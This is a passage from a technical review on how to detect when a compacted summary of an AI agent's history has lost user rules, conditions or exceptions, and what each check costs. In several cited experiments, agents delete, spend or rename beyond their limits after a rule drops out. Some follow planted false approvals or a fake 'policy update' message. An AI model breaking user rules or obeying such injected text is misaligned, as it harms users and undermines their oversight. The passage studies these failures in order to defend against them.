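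| New wording, no loss | R2 | Wait for the user's confirmation before deleting anything. | No |

A single rate over all these edits would hide which kinds of error a check misses. If most of the test cases are deleted rules, a coverage check with one item per rule will score very well, even though it misses every lost exception. The last row is there because the intact twin tests for false alarms with only one wording, and some checks wrongly flag faithful paraphrases.

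The first summary needs to be compared carefully with its source, because it may already contain errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built a test set of this kind from medical consultations, with 298 pairs in which the note has lost a fact and 202 in which it has gained or changed one. They had planned to start from notes written by clinicians, but an audit found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in all 98 of them. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The auditor was a language model applying a strict standard, which partly explains the 100% rate. If the researchers had treated these notes as intact, they would have counted a false alarm whenever a check correctly noticed a gap. They therefore repaired the notes first, and 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest check afterward.

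### Making sure the clause is gone

Deleting a fact was also difficult. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 of the attempts (56%) passed verification by models from different families. Most of the others failed because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Of 1,791 facts the researchers located in the intact notes, 32% appeared in more than one place, typically in both the patient's history and the doctor's reasoning. When the researchers deleted only the main statement and deliberately left a trace, 114 of 151 attempts passed. They discarded all 92 failures from the two sets instead of patching them.

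A short list of rules probably has less repetition than a clinical note. A summary of an agent's history may have just as much, because it often has separate sections for constraints and next steps. If an editor deletes "Delete nothing until the user confirms" from the first section, the second might still contain "Wait for confirmation, then delete the listed emails". A check that passes this summary is probably right, but the test would count the pass as a miss.

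Unnatural text can inflate a model's test score. A leftover "but" or a sentence with no object may prompt the model to flag the damaged grammar, and the test would then count that as detecting the missing condition, negation or exception.

The mix of complete and partial removals strongly affects the measured detection rate. One of the two detectors that Fox and colleagues recommend prompts a language model once to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. It flagged 53.3% of the notes that had lost every trace of a fact, 27.9% of those that kept a fragment, and 7.0% of those that restated the fact elsewhere. Its detection rate was 36.9% over all the omissions, but would have been 53.3% if the test set had contained only complete removals.

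A fact in the wrong section of a clinical note can count as an error because a later reader may look only in the correct section. An agent reads its whole summary, so it makes more sense to label an instruction as kept if it appears anywhere in the summary with its conditions.

### Choosing the threshold

Twins show whether the check scores the faulty version of a note lower than the intact one. This comparison is useful during development, but it overstates performance because in real use there is no twin. The other detector from the same study is a pipeline that lists the facts and checks them in separate calls. The cheaper of its two versions ranked the twins correctly in 78.6% of pairs, counting half of the ties as correct. Given one note at a time and allowed up to 10% false alarms, it found only 16.0% of the omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. One missing fact barely changes a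 score averaged over about 39 facts, so the scores of two unrelated notes can easily differ by more.

A practical way to set the threshold is to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and place the threshold so that no more than that share of the intact summaries scores below it. The detection rate is then the share of faulty summaries that score below the threshold. The final figures have to come from a different set of summaries, because a threshold fits the examples it was chosen on better than new ones. All versions made from one source text belong in the same set, since they share most of their content.

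Results on a small set can be misleading. Fox and colleagues let an optimizer rewrite one of their prompts and used 20 consultations to choose between versions. On those 20, the chosen version ranked 5.2 percentage points more pairs correctly than the original, but on 47 new consultations it did 2.3 points worse than the original.

Measuring a false-alarm rate also takes more intact summaries than people tend to expect. The more expensive version of the pipeline also grades how much each fact matters, and flags a note if any fact graded critical is missing. It falsely flagged 3 of 112 notes, a rate of 2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 7.6%. If a check flags none of n intact summaries, we can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating a rate under 2% therefore takes around 150 intact summaries with no flags, ideally from 150 different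 source texts.

Some detectors offer few thresholds. The single-call detector scores notes from 0 to 10 and gives most intact ones exactly 10, so the researchers flag everything below 10, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. The next stricter threshold available lowers false alarms to 0.9%, but detection falls from 36.9% to 14.3%.

### Why planted results do not transfer

Fox and colleagues also ran both detectors on 261 notes from three commercial products. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of them and found nothing wrong with the other 174. The table shows the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

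| Detector | Planted omissions | Real notes, same threshold | Real notes, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% at 2.7% | 51.7% at 22.4% | not tested |
| Single call | 36.9% at 6.2% | 85.1% at 44.2% | 32.2% at 5.2% |

At the old thresholds, both detectors flag more of everything, which mostly explains why they seem better at finding omissions. A note with a planted omission has one gap and is otherwise unusually complete, whereas a real note has small gaps throughout. The pipeline judged 2.0 facts per note to be missing from the real notes and 1.1 from the planted ones. The single call gave a perfect 10 to between 90% and 94% of the intact twins, but to only 55.8% of the real notes that the panel had cleared.

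A detector can also correctly flag a real note without identifying what was omitted. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission (51.7%) but named that omission in only 34 (39%). The 39% is approximate because the researchers matched the facts by shared words.

With a new threshold, the single call found 32.2% of the omissions with a 5.2% false-alarm rate. The researchers seem to have chosen and scored this threshold on the same notes, which would slightly inflate its results. An ordinary judge that gives one overall score found 29.9% of the omissions with a 9.8% false-alarm rate, so the single call's advantage is mainly its lower false-alarm rate.

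The false-alarm figures on real notes are upper bounds, because "cleared" only means that the panel found nothing. If the detector flags a note with an omission that the panel missed, the comparison counts that correct flag as a false alarm. Suppose the panel missed omissions in 20 of the 174 cleared notes, and the single call flagged 17 of those 20. Its false alarms would then fall from 77 to 60, out of 154 intact notes, for a rate of 39% instead of 44.2%. The true difference could be much larger, since the share of notes with something reportable rose from 27.8% to 96.5% when the researchers varied the standard for what counts.

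The same problem is likely to affect instructions, though they differ from clinical notes, because a summary that loses one exception has often blurred a few other rules. Planted losses can show which kinds of loss a check can't detect, but the threshold should come from real summaries that somebody has compared with their sources. That sample must include summaries the check passed, because reading only the flagged ones would leave the detection rate unknown, as with Chu's program.

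### How many flags are correct

Even with both rates known, the share of correct flags depends on how common losses are. Take 1,000 summaries, 200 of which have a loss, and the pipeline's rates on planted omissions:

true flags = 24.6% of 200 ≈ 49

false flags = 2.7% of 800 ≈ 22

So 69% of the flags are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 summaries had a loss, the same check would raise about 5 true flags and 26 false ones, and only 16% of the flags would be correct.

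| Detector | Summaries with a loss, out of 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, planted omissions | 200 | 49 | 22 | 69% |
| Pipeline, planted omissions | 20 | 5 | 26 | 16% |
| Single call, planted omissions | 200 | 74 | 50 | 60% |
| Single call, planted omissions | 20 | 7 | 61 | 11% |
| Single call, real notes, new threshold | 200 | 64 | 42 | 61% |
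| Single call, real notes, new threshold | 20 | 6 | 51 | 11% |

Half of the flags are correct when the share of summaries with a loss equals the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the detection and false-alarm rates. For the pipeline, that share is 2.7 / (24.6 + 2.7), or about 10%. Compacted agent histories lose constraints much more often than this, but a strong model's summaries of a short list could easily fall below it.

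These numbers are uncertain because they are calculated from uncertain rates. The pipeline's confidence interval is 0.9% to 7.6%, so the 22 false flags could be from 7 to 61.

The table also leaves out the summaries that the check passes. In the first row, the pipeline passes 929 summaries, and 151 of those (16%) have a loss, compared with 20% before the check. A pass from this detector is therefore very weak evidence that a summary is complete.

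As with the six-rule summary in the section on entailment, false alarms add up when a check tests each rule separately. If a summary keeps all of its 20 rules and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

About 266 (33%) of the 800 intact summaries in the example would be flagged. Even if the check caught all 200 losses, most of the flagged summaries would be intact. To keep the false-alarm rate for a whole summary at 2%, each of the 20 checks could have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.1%. If the errors tend to cluster in the same summaries, fewer than 33% of the intact ones are flagged, but the only way to find out how many is to test whole summaries.

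The pipeline checks about 38 facts per note but wrongly flags only 2.7% of intact notes, largely because it ignores missing facts graded below "critical". When the researchers also let missing facts from the next grade down, "supporting", trigger a flag, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but false alarms rose from 2.7% to 35.7%. A similar grading for instructions could separate bans and approval requirements from style preferences.

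### When the right label is uncertain

Calculating any of these rates requires someone to judge which summaries have a loss. Some omissions are legitimate, such as leaving out a fulfilled request, a withdrawn instruction or the reason for a rule. A workable test is to look for a realistic case in which someone who follows the summary would break the source text's rules. The omission is a loss if such a case exists and legitimate otherwise.

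Without a written standard, people and models disagree about which facts are required. In the medical study, a model extracted an average of 42.4 required facts from consultations for which the human authors had listed 24.1. A check based on the longer list would flag many notes that the authors considered complete. Fox and colleagues also had two models grade how much each fact mattered, and the models' agreement was only 0.18, where 0 is chance. Agreement between two graders reached 0.66 with written definitions and examples, but that test used different models and facts, so the definitions may not explain the whole increase.

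Even a clear standard leaves some cases undecided. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give these cases their own labels in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. A summary sentence is "Out-Dependent" if the source alone doesn't entail it, but the source and outside knowledge together do. It is "Ambiguous" if it has several readings that would get different labels. For example, one summary said that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. About 9% of the sentences in their collection were Out-Dependent, while about 6% of the sentences that GPT-5 wrote were unfaithful, so the uncertain cases are common enough to matter.

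Both labels suit instructions. R3 is ambiguous because it has two readings, and a summary that replaces three names with "the finance team" is Out-Dependent. Labeling such cases separately lets evaluators calculate the rates with and without them. If the two sets of rates differ widely, any disagreement about the detector's performance is mostly about how to label these cases.

People can also be too lenient when they judge a whole summary at once. Benchmarks normally assume that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human labels follow this rule. Five language models judged every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, and the researchers scored each summary both by the rule and by the average of its sentence scores. If one sentence out of three is unsupported, the rule gives the summary a 0, while the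 average gives it 0.67. On two of the benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average for all five models. On the other two, they did so for three of the five models.

Errors by the models could produce the same pattern, because a single wrong judgment changes the strict result more than the average. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by labeling 492 sentences by hand, and found that the models' error rates were too low to explain the pattern. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labeled "faithful", and found that 61 were unfaithful. The bias seems to exist within sentences too, as some sentences that people had labeled faithful contained an unsupported part, which is much the same kind of error as a rule that has lost its exception.

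Annotators should therefore label each rule and condition separately, so that software can mark the summary as faulty if any of them is lost. The finding also casts some doubt on published accuracy figures, because two of the four sets are part of LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark behind most of the scores for entailment checkers. A checker that correctly flags a small error in those two sets may be marked wrong.

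Using a language model to assign the labels doesn't remove the disagreement. The two judge models that Salle and colleagues used on the coding sessions labeled 19% and 24.5% of the 269 constraints as lost, or about 51 and 66, so they disagreed on at least 15. If the second judge is right and its 66 include all 51 of the first, a perfect check would flag 15 of the 218 constraints that the first judge labeled as preserved. This perfect check would have a measured false-alarm rate of 7% per constraint if it were scored against the first judge's labels.

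## What the checks cost

A check uses model time, and someone has to spend time reading what it flags. The model time depends on how often the check runs a model and how much text the model reads each time.

### Counting the calls

Let S be the number of sentences in the source text, M the number in the summary, R the number of rules and Q the number of test questions. Suppose the source text has 40 rules, one per sentence, and the summary has 10 sentences. For simplicity, suppose also that every rule has exactly one condition or exception. Each rule then needs two questions, one where the condition or exception applies and one where it doesn't, so S = R = 40, M = 10 and Q = 80.

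| Method | Calls once per source | Calls for each summary | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, sentence by sentence | none | S × M | 400 per summary |
| Entailment, whole source text as premise | none | M | 10 per summary |
| Entailment, chunks of several sizes (HallDetect) | none | 1 + 31 × M at most | 311 per summary |
| Reversed entailment, each limit as its own claim | 1 | 2R | 1 once, 80 per summary |
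| Question answering with test cases | 1 + Q | Q | 81 once, 80 per summary |
| Rule comparison by a language model | S | M + R | 40 once, 50 per summary |
| Language model asked for one overall verdict | none | 1 | 1 per summary |
| List the facts, then look them all up together | 1 | 1 | 1 once, 1 per summary |

In the question-answering row, one call writes all the questions, and Q calls answer them from the source text to confirm the expected answers. Rule comparison uses one call per sentence to extract the rules and one call per source rule to compare it with its match. A solver can do the comparisons instead, which leaves M calls per summary.

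These figures are too low for support checks that test one rule at a time. A ten-sentence summary containing 40 rules averages four per sentence, so splitting it into 40 claims quadruples the first two counts, to 1,600 and 40.

The third row comes from *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026). Its method, HallDetect, uses a language model to split the summary into claims. It then cuts the source text into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, 31 in total, and runs a small entailment model on every pair of claim and chunk. The number of runs therefore doesn't grow with the length of the source. An agent's history of 100,000 tokens might have 5,000 sentences, so comparing it sentence by sentence with a 10-sentence summary would take 50,000 runs. HallDetect would take 310 if each summary sentence contained one claim. However,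 the chunks get longer as the source does, and even a sixteenth of that history is over 6,000 tokens, more than many small entailment models can take as input.

Runs of a small entailment model and calls to a large language model can't be compared one for one. HallDetect's entailment model has 435 million parameters, fits in less than 1 GB of graphics memory and returns its probabilities in one step, whereas a language model generates its answer token by token. But the calculations add up over many runs. A model performs roughly two calculations per parameter for every token it processes. If source sentences have 20 tokens and summary sentences 40, HallDetect's entailment runs need about 46 trillion calculations for the example. Using the whole source text as the premise takes about 7 trillion with the same model, and a model with 8 billion parameters could process both texts once with about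 19 trillion. Any of these should take a modern graphics card seconds at most.

With commercial models, the length of each call affects the cost more than the number of calls. Fox and colleagues paid $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4, the model behind most of their detectors. If the summary has 400 tokens, each question 30 and each answer 5, asking the 80 questions separately sends the summary 80 times and costs about $0.09, while asking them all in one call costs about $0.01. If the questions are answered from a source text of 100,000 tokens instead, separate calls would cost $20 and a single call about $0.26, before any discount for repeated input.

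Putting many questions in one call may reduce accuracy. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long documents, compares giving Qwen3.6-Plus items to judge one at a time and in batches. Agreement with human labels was 0.053 lower with batches, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers suspect that items in the same prompt interfere with each other, but they chose batches because they were cheaper.

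### Measured prices

The best price data come from Fox and colleagues' study of clinical notes. Judges that answer one open question about a note cost from $0.004 for a single call to about $0.035 for eight calls whose answers are combined. The single call that lists the facts and looks each one up costs $0.046 because the model produces lengthy reasoning before its answer.

The two-stage version of the pipeline costs $0.094 per note. The three-stage version costs $0.45 because it adds an audit that removes weak facts and grades the rest.

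Much of the pipelines' price is for work that doesn't depend on the note. If k summaries share one source text, then:

price per summary = fixed price per source / k + price of each check

| | Fixed price per source | Price of each check | One summary per source | 4.21 summaries per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage pipeline | $0.087 | $0.008 | $0.094 | $0.028 |
| Three-stage pipeline | $0.406 | $0.044 | $0.45 | $0.140 |

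The 4.21 is the average number of notes per consultation in part of their test set, which contains several versions of each note. The two-stage pipeline becomes cheaper than the single call once three summaries share a source text. The three-stage pipeline would need around 200 summaries per source text.

An agent that compacts its history repeatedly can spread the cost of listing the rules over many summaries if the software keeps the list and reads only new messages for changes. In the ProgramBench runs, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted almost 28 times per run under the same three rules. Over 28 summaries, the two-stage price falls to about $0.01 per summary and the three-stage price to $0.06, not counting the cost of reading new messages. The time people spend correcting the list, such as the several hours spent on the airline policy in the test of Amazon's service, can also be spread over many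 summaries.

The three-stage pipeline rechecks facts that it first marked absent. This step reversed 79 of 299 such verdicts and accounts for about a third of the $0.044 cost per check, but it made no measurable difference to which notes the pipeline caught. In an early test of the two-stage pipeline, letting the model reason during the check made that step almost five times as expensive without improving the results.

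The single call, however, depends on the model's reasoning. Without it, the same prompt costs $0.008 and barely separates faulty notes from intact ones. A plausible explanation is that the model has to do both the listing and the checking in this call, while the pipeline's check starts from a finished list.

The audit accounts for 71% of the $0.45 cost. Fox and colleagues suggest grading the facts in the same call that extracts them, or using a cheaper model for extraction, but they tested neither.

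### Running time

Fox and colleagues did not measure how long their detectors take to run. Running time matters for compaction because an agent may have to wait for the check before continuing.

Other studies give only indirect evidence. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) times several versions of SelfCheckGPT, which looks for hallucinations by generating several answers to the same prompt and checking whether they agree. The question-answering version took 29 seconds with 5 samples and 62 seconds with 20. The version that asks a language model directly took 8 and 14 seconds and was slightly more accurate. A check that compares a summary with its source doesn't have to generate several answers, so its absolute times could be quite different.

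Harary and colleagues used an entailment model with 1 billion parameters to steer another model away from unsupported words as it wrote a news summary. When the summarizing model had 8 billion parameters, this added about two seconds per summary on a single data-center graphics card. Their system scores possible next words throughout the summary, so checking each finished sentence once should take less time.

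### The price of a caught loss

A cheap detector can still be a poor buy if it finds very little. Take 1,000 notes again, 200 of which have a loss:

price per caught loss = 1,000 × price per note / (200 × detection rate)

For the three-stage pipeline, this is $450 / 49, or about $9. For the single call, it is $46 / 74, or $0.62, but that figure mixes two setups, because the 36.9% detection rate comes from a majority vote over three runs and $0.046 is the cost of only one. The table lists the two setups separately.

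| Detector | Price per note | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Price per caught loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that lists critical omissions | $0.005 | 9.6% | 0.9% | $0.26 |
| Judge with one overall score, eight calls | $0.036 | 8.3% | 6.5% | $2.17 |
| Single call, one run | $0.046 | 38.6–41.0% | 6.2–9.8% | $0.56–0.60 |
| Single call, majority of three runs | $0.138 | 36.9% | 6.2% | $1.87 |
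| Two-stage pipeline | $0.094 | 16.0% | 8.5% | $2.94 |
| Three-stage pipeline | $0.45 | 24.6% | 2.7% | $9.15 |
| Three-stage pipeline, 4.21 notes per source | $0.140 | 24.6% | 2.7% | $2.85 |

The two-stage rates come from a smaller set of notes, so that row is only roughly comparable with the others. The judge that lists critical omissions has the lowest price per caught loss, but it misses 181 of the 200 losses. The price per caught loss is therefore useful only alongside the number of losses missed. That price also rises tenfold if only 20 notes in 1,000 have a loss.

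These prices leave out the people who read the flags. The three-stage pipeline names the missing fact, so a reader can look for that fact in the note. Fox and colleagues treat the single call's flag as a bare score, which sends the reader back to the whole transcript. (The prompt they print also asks for a list of omissions, so a user could probably get more out of it.)

Suppose a reader's time costs $60 an hour, a named fact takes one minute to check, and comparing a whole note with its transcript takes five minutes. The one-minute figure is loosely based on the pace of a physician who completed 70 prepared items for Fox and colleagues in 58 minutes. The $60 and five-minute figures are guesses.

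| | Three-stage pipeline | Single call, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost for 1,000 notes | $450 | $138 |
| Flags to read | 71 | 124 |
| Reading time | 71 minutes | 620 minutes |
| Part of it spent on false alarms | 22 minutes | 250 minutes |
| Total cost | $521 | $758 |
| Total cost per caught loss | about $10.60 | about $10.20 |

With reading time included, the two detectors cost nearly the same per caught loss. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a reader needs five minutes to compare a short set of instructions with its summary. If the comparison takes one minute, the single call's total cost falls to $262, or about $3.50 per caught loss.

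Paying a person to read all 1,000 notes at five minutes each would cost $5,000. Fox and colleagues report that published detection rates for human reviewers range from about 25% to 92%, so each loss caught would cost between $27 and $100.

Setting up a detector also takes reading time. To show that its false-alarm rate is under 2%, someone must confirm that about 150 summaries are intact, which at five minutes each takes 12.5 hours, or $750. For a user with only a few hundred summaries to check, this could easily exceed all the other costs.

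### A detector built to be cheap

Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, avoid large models altogether. Their detector, EmbedKDECheck, runs on an ordinary processor with 2.4 GB of memory. It compares the words in the two texts:

1. Use an embedding model to turn every word in the source text and the summary into a list of numbers.
2. Shorten the lists, then estimate how densely the summary's words fill each region of the resulting space.
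3. Look up the density at each source word. A low density means that the summary has no similar word, so the source word gets a high omission score.
4. Use the highest word score as the score for the whole summary, and flag the summary if it exceeds a threshold.

If a report says that a patient "underwent hepatectomy and showed no postoperative infection" and the summary says only that the patient "underwent surgery", then "hepatectomy" and "infection" should get high scores.

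The researchers tested the method on summaries of synthetic French medical reports, and half of the summaries had omissions. It flagged 88% of those, and 93% of its flags were correct, which implies that it also flagged about 7% of the complete summaries. Two methods that prompted GPT-4 flagged 99% of the summaries with omissions, but only 68% of their flags were correct, so they must also have flagged nearly half of the complete summaries.

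The researchers estimate that EmbedKDECheck needs 0.11 trillion calculations, compared with between 2 trillion and 8,804 trillion for the other methods. The exact ratios are unreliable because they estimated the GPT figures from model size and their own from running time, but the detector clearly needs very little computation.

The test was much easier than finding a lost exception. To create the omissions, the researchers deleted about half of each report's sentences before GPT-4 summarized it. They deleted that many because smaller deletions often caused only minor omissions or none.

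On the six email rules, the detector might flag the loss of "legal" from R1. It would almost certainly miss the reversal of R5, because "mark", "messages" and "read" are still in the summary, and "do not" still appears in the sentence about the calendar. It could also flag a harmless omission, such as the user's trip on Friday. EmbedKDECheck could help catch summaries that have lost whole topics, but the test provides no evidence that it can catch the loss or reversal of a single condition.

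### Running a cheap check first

One way to save money is a cascade, in which a cheap check reads every summary and a more expensive one reads only those that the first has flagged. The software reports a loss if both checks flag the summary. If the first check flags a share f of all summaries, then:

price per summary = price of first check + f × price of second check

Suppose we first run the majority version of the single call on all 1,000 notes. It flags 74 notes with a loss and 50 without. Running the three-stage pipeline on these 124 notes costs $56, which brings the total for the cascade to $194, compared with $450 for running the pipeline on all 1,000.

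But the first check has already passed the other 126 notes with a loss, and the second never sees them. Even a perfect second check could confirm only 74 of the 200 losses:

detection rate of the cascade = detection rate of the first check × share of its true flags that the second check confirms

The second factor is at most 1, so the cascade can't detect more than its first check does. With the real pipeline, it would detect much less. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the pipeline would confirm 24.6% of the 74, or about 18 losses, along with one false alarm. The real number is probably higher because the detectors tend to flag the same notes. Both flagged a faulty note in 52 of the study's 112 consultations, compared with about 41 expected under independence. Part of that overlap arises because some consultations have more faulty notes than others.

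A cascade therefore needs a first check that misses almost nothing, and such a check usually flags too many notes to save much. One judge in the study makes a checklist from the transcript and flags 67.7% of the notes with an omission, but also 50.9% of the intact ones. As a first stage, it would send 543 of the 1,000 notes to the pipeline and still miss 65 of the 200 losses.

An entailment model that tests only support takes little compute to run, but if it were the first stage, a summary whose only fault is a lost rule like R2 would never reach the coverage check.

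To find more losses, the software has to run the second check on the summaries that the first one passed, and report a loss if either check finds one. In the example, running the pipeline on 876 notes would cost $394. At least one check flagged a faulty note in 84 of the 112 consultations, compared with 77 for the single call alone. The false-alarm rate would rise to between 6.2% and 8.9%, depending on how often both checks wrongly flag the same intact note.

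## What to do when a condition is reported lost

When a condition is flagged as lost, the software can write a new summary and check it again, insert the missing text word for word, go back to the source text, or stop and ask the user. The choice depends on what the detector reports and how much harm the loss could do.

### What happens if the rule stays lost

Chen (2026) measured that harm in *Governance Decay*, using rules similar to those in the email example. In each session, an agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did some ordinary work, and then received a request that would break the rule. Across seven models and nine rules, no agent broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when they were never given the rule.

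Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where a judge model found it in the summary, and in 38% of the 315 sessions where the judge did not find it. Some of these sessions contained planted text meant to push the rule out of the summary, so the comparison isn't limited to ordinary compaction. In a cleaner test with GLM-5.1, violations fell from 60% of sessions to zero when the missing rule was added to the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly reports that agents overstepped their limits in 87% of cases when the compacted context omitted the constraints and in none when it kept them.

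Losing a rule increased violations most when the model couldn't have inferred the rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Violations of one company-specific rule, a $100 spending limit similar to R3, rose by 43 points.

### What each kind of flag allows

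| What the flag contains | Repair it supports |
|---|---|
| Only a score | Write a new summary |
| The missing rule, in the detector's words | Insert the rule, after comparing the wording with the source text |
| The missing rule and its place in the source text | Copy the rule word for word |
| The rule and the summary sentence that conflicts with it | Replace that sentence |

The system can keep the source text or ask the user after any of these flags, but a user who sees only a score has very little to respond to.

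A retry can only be as good as the detector that decides when to stop. Let q be the share of summaries that have lost a rule, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. If the software keeps writing summaries until one passes, then:

share of accepted summaries with a loss = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f))

In the inbox experiment, three quarters of the summaries had lost the instruction. Even with a detector that catches 90% of losses and has a 10% false-alarm rate, a quarter of the accepted summaries would still lack it, and the software would write 3.3 summaries on average to get one accepted. These figures are correct only if the attempts are independent, but the same model with the same prompt will probably tend to drop the same rule again.

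It therefore makes sense to change something before retrying. One option is to allow a longer summary. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%. Another is to use a different summarizer, since violations in Chen's tests depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Asking explicitly for constraints also helps, but retention can stay low. When Wang and colleagues added a request to preserve every lasting constraint with its conditions, retention on the chat histories rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

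Inserting a named rule takes less computation and is more predictable. Most false alarms are also nearly harmless, because a rule that was already in the summary just appears twice. The rules in Chen's tests took about 47 tokens each time. Software that inserts rules automatically can therefore use a looser threshold than software that sends every flag to a person. The clinical pipeline that found 59.0% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 35.7% would be tiresome for a human reader, but those rates could be acceptable for automatic insertion.

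Keeping the source text is often practical too, because users write only a small part of an agent's history. The tool-using histories in the study by Wang and colleagues averaged 100,000 tokens but only nine user messages. The software could keep those nine messages in full and summarize everything else. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) used hospital records and two small models to compare rereading the records with maintaining notes on them. On short records, every method based on notes used at least twice as many tokens as rereading. On records of about 10,000 tokens, after 2 to 14 uses the notes had taken fewer tokens in total than rereading everything, but rereading only the relevant documents still took the fewest. The study covered medication lists, not instructions, but the result supports keeping a short source text instead of repeatedly repairing a summary of it.

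Asking the user makes sense when the source text is unclear, as with the two readings of R3, or when the next action can't be undone. The question is easy to answer if it names the rule, as in "Should I still wait for your confirmation before deleting email?" But every false alarm interrupts the user, and someone who gets this question after every compaction will probably stop reading it.

### Repairing R1 and R2

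R2 is missing from the summary altogether, so the software can insert it without changing anything else. Copying "Do not delete any email until I confirm" into notes that the agent wrote for itself creates a small problem, because "I" could now mean the agent. It is safer to keep the words but name the speaker:

The user wrote: "Do not delete any email until I confirm." The user has not confirmed any deletion so far.

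The second sentence records the current status, which the rule alone doesn't show. The software should take that status from the user's messages, since an agent may mistake its own words for approval.

R1 needs a different repair because the summary already contains a faulty version, which the software should replace with R1 as the user wrote it. If the software only appended the original R1 and left "Archive newsletters older than 30 days" in place, the two rules together would still require the assistant to archive old newsletters from the legal team, because the shorter rule entails the longer one, as the opening example showed. A human reader would probably guess that the longer version corrects the shorter one, but the agent may not. After replacing the sentence, the software can check the repaired summary with the two test questions for R1 from the question-answering check.

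Chu's experiments with agents that summarize their own work also favor replacement. When a summary contained a planted false approval, the next agent took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Appending the correct permissions reduced this only to 42 runs, while replacing the false sentence with neutral filler reduced it to 1. But rewriting can have side effects. In one set of tests, replacing an invented restriction with the true permission stopped most needless requests for approval, but the number of runs with rule violations rose from 8 to 18 out of 148. In another set, that number barely changed.

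A detector that distinguishes dropped rules from contradicted ones makes this choice easier. The judge that Salle and colleagues used on coding sessions labels each constraint as preserved, dropped or contradicted. The software can insert a dropped rule, but when a rule is contradicted, as R5 was, it must also remove the sentence that reverses the rule.

### Comparing with the instructions still in force

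The software should compare each new summary with the original instructions. If the first summary loses R2 and the software compares the second only with the first, the check passes because both lack R2. A rule can also weaken gradually. "Ask first if an invoice is over $500" might become "ask about large invoices" and then "ask about unusual invoices". Each new version looks like an acceptable paraphrase of the one before it, but the last would let the assistant pay an ordinary $900 invoice without asking.

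Comparing each summary with the original also gives the detector more than one chance to find a loss, whereas comparing it with the previous summary gives only one, when the rule first disappears. A detector that finds a given loss 37% of the time has a 75% chance of finding it within three summaries (1 − 0.63^3) if its errors are independent. The real gain is probably smaller, because a detector that overlooks a loss once is likely to overlook it again.

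Once the user changes a rule, its original wording is no longer the right standard for checking summaries. Suppose the user later writes, "You can delete spam without asking." The rule is now "Do not delete any email until I confirm, except spam." If the software still compares summaries with the old R2, it may insert the old ban into a correct summary. A list of rules should therefore keep both messages, mark which rule the later one changes, and include the current version for the check to use. When it isn't clear whether a message changes a rule, the software should ask the user.

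Withdrawn approvals need the same treatment. Chu traced 42 summaries with false approvals in the later tests. In 18 of them, the agent had seen an approval withdrawn before it wrote the summary. In one case, a colleague approved renaming a folder and took the approval back two steps later. The summary mentioned only the approval, and the next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. A coverage check can catch the omission if the withdrawal has its own entry in the list.

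The agent may also accept a change the user never made. When Chen inserted a message that posed as an official policy update, violations of a protected rule rose from 0% to 17%. Labeling the rule as impossible to override from within the conversation reduced the rate only to 10%. The software should record changes only from the user's own messages and shouldn't leave the agent to judge who wrote a piece of text.

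### Checking before the agent continues

A check is most useful before the summary replaces the history, while the agent can still work from the full text. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, built a system that does this:

1. When the history gets too long, one process starts writing a summary while the agent keeps working from the full history.
2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken a few more steps, on average 2.1 in web research and 3.7 in coding.
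3. A judge model checks whether the summary supports the plan behind those steps and contains the facts they rely on. It scores each from 0 to 10 and averages the two.
4. If the average is at least 7, the agent switches to the summary and keeps the recent steps in full. Otherwise, the system repairs the summary using the judge's explanation. If that fails, it starts a fresh compaction.

The new steps come from an agent that hasn't seen the summary, so they give independent evidence of what the agent needs. The judge rejected 1.0–3.5% of summaries in web research and 5.4–8.5% in coding. Compared with ordinary compaction, the share of tasks solved rose by 1.3–4.6 percentage points in web research and 2.6–8.8 points in coding. Running time fell by 11–40% because the agent didn't have to wait for the summary. In one coding comparison, a version that worked in parallel but accepted every summary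 had about the same accuracy as ordinary compaction, so the improvement there came from the check.

These results concern finished tasks. Slipstream would probably miss many lost rules because its judge receives only the summary and the next few steps, not the user's instructions. If the agent is listing emails and its reasoning doesn't mention the ban on deleting, the judge has no evidence that R2 ever existed. Salle and colleagues instead gave their judge a list of constraints, with a warning that a rule that seemed irrelevant at the moment might still apply to future work.

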